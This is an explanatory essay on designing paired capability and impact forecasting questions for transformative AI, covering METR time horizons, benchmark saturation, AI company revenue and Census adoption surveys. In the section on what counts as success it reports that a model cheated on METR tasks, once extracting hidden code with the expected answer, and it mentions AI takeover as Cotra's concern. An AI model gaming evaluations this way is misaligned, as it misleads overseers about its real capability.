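# Paired capability and impact questions for tracking transformative AI

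## What paired questions are and why they are asked

Paired capability and impact questions are a way to forecast progress in artificial intelligence. One question in each pair is about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, and the other is about how widely people will have adopted AI or how much the economy will have changed. Forecasters answer the two separately, then say how they think the first bears on the second. The method suits tracking transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Definitions of the term differ on whether the effect must have happened or need only be possible, so forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive are ambiguous too.

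### Questions and what they resolve on

A forecasting question is a question about the future whose author fixes the possible answers in advance. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, forecasters then assign probabilities to those answers. Each question has resolution criteria, which "spell out how and when a question will resolve", according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. The guidelines also recommend the clairvoyance test, which comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because even a clairvoyant would need to know what "decline" means. The guidelines suggest replacing it with narrower questions that pass, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings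 before 2050.

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* warns that it can be hard to tell how closely a narrower question follows what the asker cares about. The gap can widen over a long horizon. For example, a country might keep first place in the rankings but lose its allies. "Will AI transform the economy?" is the same kind of question as the one about American decline, and replacing it with a pair of narrower questions has the same drawback.

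A capability question resolves on what an AI system does under stated test conditions. For example, one could ask whether, before 2030, a robot will empty and reload the dishwashers in twenty kitchens it has never entered as fast as a person, with an independent laboratory timing both. Uptake means the use of AI and spending on it, which can be measured in users, firms, assisted work hours or revenue. For the robot, one could ask whether a tenth of US households will own one by 2032. An economic outcome is a change in output, productivity, employment or wages, such as a one-fifth fall in the number of kitchen hands working in US restaurants.

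An impact question resolves on uptake or on an economic outcome, so the last two examples both qualify. Both kinds measure what people did with the machine outside the test, but their answers can differ. For example, households might buy millions of the robots without any kitchen hands losing their jobs. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts of both uptake, measured by the share of work hours in which people use generative AI, and economic outcomes, measured by GDP growth and labour force participation.

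### The "if" in Cotra's definition

An influential definition of transformative AI comes from Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a draft report on its timing while at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she meant software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She quantified this as growth becoming ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

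In a passage that the Metaculus user nostramus quotes in the background to a question, her report notes that growth in world output rose tenfold, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. By analogy, it defines transformative AI as software that causes another tenfold acceleration, assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. The world economy now grows at 2 to 3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration would mean growth of 20 to 30% a year, and the economy would more than double within four years.

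The proviso changes which event a forecaster is dating. Suppose that software of this power exists in 2032, but power supply, licensing and old habits slow its adoption, and world growth first reaches 20% in 2041. Transformative AI would then have arrived in 2032 under the wording with the "if", but in 2041 under a wording that requires the growth. Two forecasters who both expect this sequence could give dates nine years apart, and a survey would show a disagreement that doesn't exist. Forecasters who disagree could also both answer "2035", one dating the software and the other the growth, and the survey would show them as agreeing.

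The "if" also makes the definition hard to put to the clairvoyance test. A clairvoyant sees the world as it will be, with AI used wherever people have actually deployed it. The definition concerns a world where AI is deployed everywhere it would be profitable, and no statistical office publishes that world's growth rate, so forecasters need an observable proxy. Cotra used the year in which the computation needed to train a single transformative model would become affordable, and she acknowledged the proxy's weakness. A collection of specialised models might transform the economy sooner, while shortages of data or training environments might delay the transformation even after the computation became affordable. Her proxy therefore gives a third date, which may fall before or after the software arrives.

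She still defined transformative AI by its impact because this let her refer to what she cared about without first settling whether the AI would be one program or many, or whether it could have feelings. She conceded to Filan that the drawback was a lack of concreteness.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which extends Cotra's framework, distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is the transition from significantly capable AI to AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks. Impact takeoff is the transition from AI that significantly affects the world to AI that transforms it. Davidson thinks a fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but that either could be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep advanced AI out of the economy and then ease over decades, making impact takeoff slow even if capabilities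 takeoff is fast. Or firms might adopt more advanced systems with less delay than earlier ones, making impact takeoff faster than capabilities takeoff.

Scarce physical inputs can also limit the impact of capable AI. In Davidson's growth model, even an unlimited supply of cognitive labour multiplies GDP by only about four if physical capital and technology stay at their current levels. Davidson thought impact was probably more important than capability and harder to forecast, since more factors influence it. He still put most of his emphasis on capability, partly because economic measures lag behind it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has raised the same objection to GDP.

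Davidson's capability milestones are conditional, much like Cotra's. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, his starting point is AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He estimates that such AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if people deployed it wherever it was profitable. Until they do, the $10 trillion measures capability in dollars, though a reader could easily mistake it for a GDP forecast.

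### One number, two doubts

Forecasts of AI's economic effects are, as Karger and colleagues put it, unavoidably joint forecasts, because they depend on both what AI systems will be able to do and how the technology will spread into firms and households (its diffusion). A forecaster who predicts little growth may expect limited capabilities or limited diffusion, and readers can't tell which from the growth figure alone.

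Karger and colleagues report, for example, that the economist Daron Acemoglu concludes that realistic near-term adoption of AI adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital together). He argues that most of the tasks now exposed to AI are of low value, or that AI cannot yet do them reliably, or both. A better model could do the tasks more reliably, but it would not make them more valuable. Anyone who wants to know how far to revise the estimate after an advance in AI therefore has to separate the two reasons first.

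Two invented forecasters make the problem exact. Ines and Marek both expect growth of 2% a year in the early 2030s if AI remains a modest tool. Ines gives a 90% chance that highly capable AI will exist by 2030, but thinks that it would raise growth only to 2.5%, because hospitals, courts and building sites change slowly. Marek gives it a 10% chance, and thinks that it would raise growth to 6.5%. Their expected growth rates are:

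Ines: 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 2% = 2.45%

Marek: 0.1 × 6.5% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.45%

Any other forecaster whose probability of the capability, multiplied by the boost to growth, comes to 0.45 points would give the same forecast. Now suppose that in 2029 a convincing test shows that the highly capable AI exists. Ines raises her forecast from 2.45% to 2.5%, while Marek raises his to 6.5%. A finance ministry that had collected only their growth forecasts would have thought they agreed, and would discover the four-point gap when it most needed advice. If it had also asked each of them for the probability of the capability, and for growth with and without it, it would have known about the gap from the start. It would also have known that test results could overturn Marek's forecast, while Ines would change hers mainly in response to news about how fast organisations adopt AI.

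The forecasts match exactly only because they are averages. A survey that asked for medians would separate the two, because Marek gives the modest case a 90% chance and his median would be near 2%. That would hardly be better, though, because his answer would then look like that of someone who thinks AI could never affect growth.

Economists more often think like Ines, at least in the survey by Karger and colleagues. They expected substantial progress in AI but growth close to its past trend, and most often cited slow diffusion as the reason.

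Cotra makes a case for keeping the two parts together. At the start of 2026 she proposed a new milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, along with the chips, power supply and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. People could build AI capable of this and still run the power stations themselves, so the milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. She calls that dependence "a feature rather than a bug". She expects the companies that make AI and its hardware to race to automate their own work once they can, and she thinks anyone who expects otherwise has a real and important disagreement with her.

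Cotra is probably right about that, and the combination is what matters for her purpose of judging whether AI systems could take over the world. But a sceptic who gives her milestone a 5% chance by 2036 may doubt that robots will be able to maintain a power grid, or that anyone will let them. Cotra would need a second question to find out which, and the two doubts call for different evidence.

### The running pair

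One pair can serve as the standing example, under the letters C and I.

C: an independent evaluation shows an AI system succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

I: official statistics show US employment of software developers at least 10% below its 2025 level.

C is a capability question. The eight hours are how long the tasks would take a human, which is a measure of their difficulty. The AI system may need far less time, or more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses this approach. Cotra, who now works there, calls it the most useful way of making such test results intuitive in her Planned Obsolescence newsletter post *I underestimated AI capabilities again (2026)*. Forecasters have already answered a question very close to C. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median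 expert gave even odds that an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more by 2030. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy, and 2037 among the general public. Cotra's post is a reason to treat the later dates with some suspicion. She made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and when she wrote the post about a month later, those for software engineering already seemed to her much too conservative.

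I is an impact question, and it resolves on an economic outcome, whether or not AI caused it. If developer employment falls by 10% because of a recession, or because firms move the work abroad, I resolves yes.

The impact question does not require AI to be the cause, because economists can disagree about what caused a change in employment. Karger and colleagues summarise evidence on early-career jobs that illustrates this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others after generative AI came into wide use. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was unrelated to which firms had adopted the technology, so something other than AI may have caused it. If the impact question required AI to be the cause, whoever resolved it would have to settle such a dispute. Metaculus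 asks in its guidelines for criteria that leave little room for discretion, and a count of developers leaves very little. Forecasters can ask about the cause in a separate question and resolve the impact question without waiting for the answer.

The capability (C) does not guarantee the impact (I) either. AI that does a day's programming might make software so cheap that firms order much more of it and keep all their developers busy. Economic theory does not settle whether employment would fall. Karger and colleagues note that rapid technological change could raise or lower employment in the short run, partly because automating some tasks often raises the value of others.

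Once C and I have deadlines, a forecaster's probability for I therefore has to cover two routes, one through C and one without it:

P(I) = P(C) × P(I given C) + P(not C) × P(I given not C)

Suppose someone gives the capability event C an 80% chance, and gives the impact event I a 25% chance if C happens and a 10% chance if it does not. They should then give I a 22% chance overall, with 20 points coming from cases where C happens and 2 from cases where it does not. Not all of the 20 points are due to AI, since a recession can also happen in a world where C has happened.

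## Writing the capability question

The capability question, C, is whether an AI system succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. As worded, it fails the clairvoyance test because a clairvoyant would still have to ask which tasks are included, what counts as success, how much the AI may spend, what software surrounds it, who runs the evaluation, whether an unreleased model counts, and what happens if the evaluation falls out of use. In 2026, most of these gaps produced contradictory headline numbers.

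### How METR measures a time horizon

C borrows its form from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation now applies it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time:

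p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h divided by 4^(1/b). If b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, including these for two models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI:

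| Model and release | 80% horizon, minutes | 95% interval, minutes | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 49 | 21 to 105 | 4.9 | 2.7 to 10.4 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 66 | 32 to 132 | 5.9 | 3.3 to 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 70 | 27 to 170 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 60.6 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR brackets a model between tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She adds that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this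 suite, Time Horizon 1.1.

C isn't safe, even though eight hours is less than 16. In the table, the 50% horizon is between five and ten times the 80% horizon. A system that only just met C would therefore have a 50% horizon of roughly 40 to 80 hours, and its curve would depend on very long tasks that the suite hardly contains. On 20 November 2026, METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Resolving C with confidence requires longer tasks of this sort.

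### Which tasks

The choice of tasks can move the answer by years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 35% of the company's own research tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The forecast and the measurement could both be right, because they cover different kinds of work. Naam, however, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like OpenAI's as proof that METR's chart misleads people about real work.

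A fixed suite is useful because successive models face the same tasks and a program can score the results. A company's own tasks are closer to developers' paid work, but they change from month to month and outsiders can't inspect them. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources, and seldom penalize mistakes. METR concedes much of this. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and says that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. These are good reasons not to infer job losses from C, but they matter less for C itself, provided that it says "self-contained software tasks" and nobody reads that as "a developer's working day".

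A model's estimated time horizon also depends on the version of the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved to its present suite, its estimates for the same models changed: GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Other researchers use the term "time horizon" for quite different tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but on a suite where the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning.

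Tests that regularly replace their problems also need care, because if a question counts the best score on any set of problems, one easy set can settle it for good. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the best accuracy that AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. According to a note below the post, there were only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more even if models do worse on later problems.

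### What counts as success

Of METR's two published figures, the 50% horizon is easier to measure, but the 80% horizon is a better indicator of whether someone could hand over the work without checking all of it. The choice can change how much progress is measured. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by four minutes. An employer might prefer a 99% horizon, but METR says that measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For a question paired with developer employment, 80% is a reasonable compromise.

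"80% of the time" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the system always completes four tasks in five or that it has a four-in-five chance on every task. METR's results fall between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. C should use the fitted curve, which averages over tasks and attempts, and should exclude scores that take the best of several tries.

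It should also guard against chance overestimates. C resolves on the first system to cross the line, so one overestimate among the many models that METR tests would settle it. Requiring the whole 95% interval to lie above eight hours would fix this but might delay resolution by years. A milder rule would require a central estimate of eight hours and a lower end of at least four. For Opus 4.6, the lower end of the 80% interval was 39% of the central estimate, so this rule would require a slightly tighter measurement than METR achieved in February.

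The way cheating is scored can also change a model's measured time horizon. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct test software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several of the informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

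A question writer can still choose among the three rules for scoring cheating. Counting it as success would measure how well a model breaks tests. Excluding it is fairer to a model that could have done the task without cheating, but removes results where there are fewest. The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably understates what some models can do and depends on METR catching them. It is still the best of the three for C, because an employer who orders a program does not get what they ordered if it only games the tests.

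### What the AI may spend, and what surrounds it

A cost limit tied to wages makes a capability question about when firms might buy a technology, rather than when it becomes possible at any price. The Forecasting Research Institute included such a limit in its question on artificial general intelligence, which it defines partly by a running cost of at most five times that of equivalent human labour.

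Cost can also affect which model appears to be ahead. Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index at its maximum effort setting but ties with its rivals at the next setting down. However, a wage-based limit only works if evaluators publish what each task cost, and METR sets its limits in tokens (the units of text a model processes) and time. A wage-based limit might also exclude the way firms actually use AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI came to $2,400 a day at list prices in October, and use at the 90th percentile came to $23,000. C can therefore use the evaluator's usual budget and leave affordability to a companion question with the same wording and a price limit.

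The harness is the software that connects a model to a test, gives it tools and determines what it can remember. The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores, published on the same day in September 2026, as 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness. The 99.9% result cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the 62.7% result.

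Suppose someone had asked in the spring whether any AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027. In September, both yes and no would have been defensible answers. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface, and believes a future general intelligence should be able to cope with that interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued the other side in July. It describes raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by switching on the two memory features that OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI argued that evaluations with both features on come closest to how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex.

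Both sides have a point, and the choice should depend on the question's purpose. To follow progress from model to model, a forecaster needs the harness to stay the same. Otherwise the result is a comparison like the one TNW and others printed, which set Astra's 99.9% on one harness beside Sol's 7.8% on another. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects that comparison. To anticipate effects on employment, a forecaster wants to know what the model can do with the software that customers would have. C is paired with an employment question, so it should allow any general-purpose harness that nobody has adapted to the test tasks. This fits METR's practice of choosing and adjusting a harness for each model on a separate set of practice tasks.

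### Who runs the test, and on which models

Developers can test every model they make on the day they finish it, but they also choose the test settings and which results to publish. Independent evaluators are slower and cover fewer models. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. At one point in 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time-horizon measurement. If C depends on METR alone, it may resolve months after the capability exists.

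C should also define "independent" to mean that the developer neither owns the evaluator nor runs or scores the test. Requiring complete independence might leave C with no evaluator, because few outsiders could test a frontier model thoroughly under better terms than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the published text. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

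Counting unreleased models would bring the resolution date closer to the date when the capability first existed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic covered three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had put the acceleration in its models' progress at 1.7 times, and METR estimated 1.9 because it had data on the newer models. But forecasters can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

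C should count only released models, even though this makes its date depend on when the developer chooses to release and misses capabilities that developers withhold. C should also define "released". METR's page is for public models, but its entry of 8 May 2026 is for a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview marked "early". A workable definition is that customers outside the company can use the model, even if the company selects them.

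### When the test itself fails

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a long time a standard measure of coding ability. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 survey in which forecasters were about right overall on a group of benchmarks that included it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and declared that the test had lost its value. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. The answer to a question about reaching 95% would therefore have depended partly on whether models could reproduce the expected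 answers to faulty problems. Yet anyone could still run the test, so a clause that covered only its formal withdrawal would not have applied.

When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September Astra reached 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, about 14 months after its launch, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. A question that required 40 solved problems would have become harder when the set shrank from 50 to 43, while one that required 80% would still have been usable. A question that became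 void on saturation would have been voided when it should have resolved yes.

If a test stops working before anyone reaches the threshold, the organiser can resolve the question as no, substitute another test, or cancel the question. Resolving it as no is simple but penalises forecasters who were right about AI but didn't foresee that the test would stop working. Substituting another test keeps the forecasts useful but requires some discretion from the organiser. Cancelling the question wastes the forecasts, so it should be the last resort.

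### Resolution criteria for C

*Will an independent evaluation published by 31 December 2028 show an AI system with an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on self-contained software tasks?*

1. **Tasks.** The evaluation uses METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite or a later suite that METR presents as its replacement. If METR gives a separate figure for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, that figure counts. Task length means METR's estimate of the time a skilled person new to the project needs.
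2. **Success.** The central estimate of the 80% horizon is at least eight hours, and the lower end of its 95% interval is at least four. The estimate uses every valid run, with no selection of the best attempt.
3. **Cheating.** Runs that the evaluator classes as cheating count as failures. If the evaluator publishes several estimates, the one that follows this rule counts.
4. **Reliability.** An estimate that the evaluator calls unreliable or not robust doesn't count, unless the evaluator also states that the true value is at least eight hours.
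5. **Cost.** The evaluator's usual limits on tokens and time apply. There is no limit in dollars.
6. **Harness.** Any general-purpose harness is allowed if nobody has adapted it to the test tasks and no person helps during a run.
7. **Evaluator.** METR, or another organisation that no AI developer owns and that runs and scores METR's suite itself. A developer's own results don't count.
8. **Models.** Customers outside the developer can use the model by 31 December 2028, whether or not the developer selects them.
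9. **Corrections.** The organiser waits 60 days after publication and uses the figure that then stands. Later corrections don't reopen the question.
10. **Fallback.** If METR goes 12 months without publishing a time horizon, or declares its suite invalid without replacing it, the organiser may use another independent suite. That suite must contain at least 20 software tasks for which skilled people took eight hours or longer, and clauses 2 to 9 apply to it. If no such suite exists by the deadline, the organiser cancels the question. Saturation alone does not trigger this clause.

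Clause 9 includes the 60 days because METR corrects its figures, as it did in March 2026 when it fixed a statistical mistake that had affected its published horizons. Clause 4 rules out all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. An author should check METR's newest figures on the day the question opens, and raise the eight-hour threshold if a model has already reached it.

### Published forecasts for C

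The Forecasting Research Institute asked about "80% success on software tasks requiring 8 hours or more". The median forecasts were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The quoted phrase might mean that the curve reaches 80% at eight hours, as in C, or that success averages 80% over all tasks at least that long. The average is harder to reach. With b at 0.6, a system with an 80% horizon of exactly eight hours would succeed on only about 60% of forty-hour tasks.

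The survey's baseline also went out of date while the survey was running. When it opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

From there, eight hours is another 1.4 doublings away. METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and at that rate a model would reach eight hours around the end of February 2027. Newsroom America gives a faster rate of one doubling every four months, at which a model would have reached eight hours in late October 2026. Both rates describe the 50% horizon, though METR finds that the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend.

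There are reasons to expect a later date than these. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, so raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the past trend may therefore reflect an easier range of task lengths that AI has now passed. Measurement could add further delay, since METR logged no update to its time-horizon page between 8 May and 6 October.

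Even so, the experts' median of 2030 looks late. It would mean that the 80% horizon takes more than three years to grow from three hours to eight, less than a tripling. Yet it nearly quadrupled in about six months, from 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The superforecasters' date of 2028 allows for both a slower trend and a slow evaluator. The earlier worked example's 80% chance of C by the end of 2028 is therefore easier to defend than the experts' median suggests.

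## Writing the impact question

The impact question, I, is whether official statistics show US employment of software developers at least 10% below its 2025 level. Even someone who could see the future would need to know which statistics to use, who counts as a software developer, and which year to check. The question writer also has to decide whether employment is the right measure. Firms have to buy and use AI before it can change their output or payroll, so measures of uptake usually change sooner than economic outcomes.

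### Six measures

The table runs from the measure that should respond to AI soonest to the one that should respond last.

| Measure | Publisher | How often | Usual delay | What can change later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of AI companies | The companies, or reporters with unnamed sources | Quarterly, with looser figures in between | About five weeks for filed accounts | Definitions differ between companies |
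| Firms using AI | US Census Bureau | Every two weeks | Weeks | The wording of the question |
| Work hours in which people use AI | Academic researchers | Quarterly | Months | Which workers and tools count |
| Employment by occupation | Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) | Yearly | About 11 months | The classification of occupations |
| Labour productivity | BLS | Quarterly | Five weeks | A revised estimate after ten weeks |
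| GDP | Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) | Quarterly | One month | Second and third estimates, then annual revisions |

GDP is last in the table because AI has to be large relative to the whole economy before it shows up there, even though GDP figures come out much sooner than counts of workers by occupation. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in July to September 2026, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. At an annual rate, that is about a third of one per cent of US GDP, even if every customer had been American.

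### Revenue

A company's "annual revenue" can mean at least three things. One is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at that rate for a year, according to Financial Express' report on its stock-listing filing, *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Another is a run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year (You and Bye, *An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026). Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion as of 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The third is revenue over the past twelve months, which was about $35 billion as of September ($6.6 million per employee times 5,300 employees). If a question had asked whether Anthropic's annual revenue would pass $50 billion by the end of October, the answer would have been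 yes by the first two measures and no by the third.

Questions about OpenAI are harder to write because it has not disclosed its accounts, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) points out. At the end of September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. But OpenAI told investors that month that it was earning about $50 billion a year, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site. An unnamed source then put the quarter's revenue at $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized.

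Fast growth explains some of the spread, since the latest month exceeds the quarter's average. If OpenAI grew steadily by 50% over the quarter, September brought in about $3.8 billion, for a run rate of about $46 billion, which is close to what the company told investors. A run rate of $70 billion would require $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. That is less than two average months of the previous quarter, when OpenAI reportedly brought in $6.7 billion. Mills' sources may have been counting something else, such as signed contracts.

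Adding the two companies' revenues together is also risky, because Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Revenue can also stay flat while use grows, as when a company halves its price and sells twice as much. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, says people should count tokens instead. He has an obvious interest in saying so while OpenAI's revenue trails Anthropic's, but tokens do come closer to measuring use.

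A revenue question should therefore name a company, a quarter and a filed figure, and exclude run rates and press reports. Question writers can now do this for Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026. A filing is still the company's own account, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy.

### How the Census Bureau's series broke

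The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked about use "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any business function" (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could now answer yes.

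According to EIG, an economic think tank, 10% of firms used AI in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% in early November under the new one. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, gives about 18% for the end of the year. Allen also calculates that use under the old wording had grown by 3.9 percentage points over the previous year. At that pace, the 7.3-point rise that the new wording produced within weeks would have taken almost two years.

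Suppose someone had asked in September 2025 whether this survey would show 15% of firms using AI by the end of the year. A forecaster who knew the trend would have given a very low probability, but the question would have resolved yes. The old series could also mislead readers. That November, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used it to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Anyone who joined the old series to the new one would have seen a boom start in the same month.

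No single multiplier can make the old and new figures comparable. Among the five large industries Allen compares, the new wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Multiplying all the old figures by 1.7, which roughly fits the national average, would make past use look too low in manufacturing and too high in professional services. Poleg (2026) takes a better approach in *Firms using AI*, charting the two wordings as separate series with a visible gap. A question writer can also keep the wordings separate by quoting the survey's wording in the criteria. If the Bureau changes that wording before the threshold is reached, the organiser should cancel the question and open a new one, because the forecasters were predicting a different quantity.

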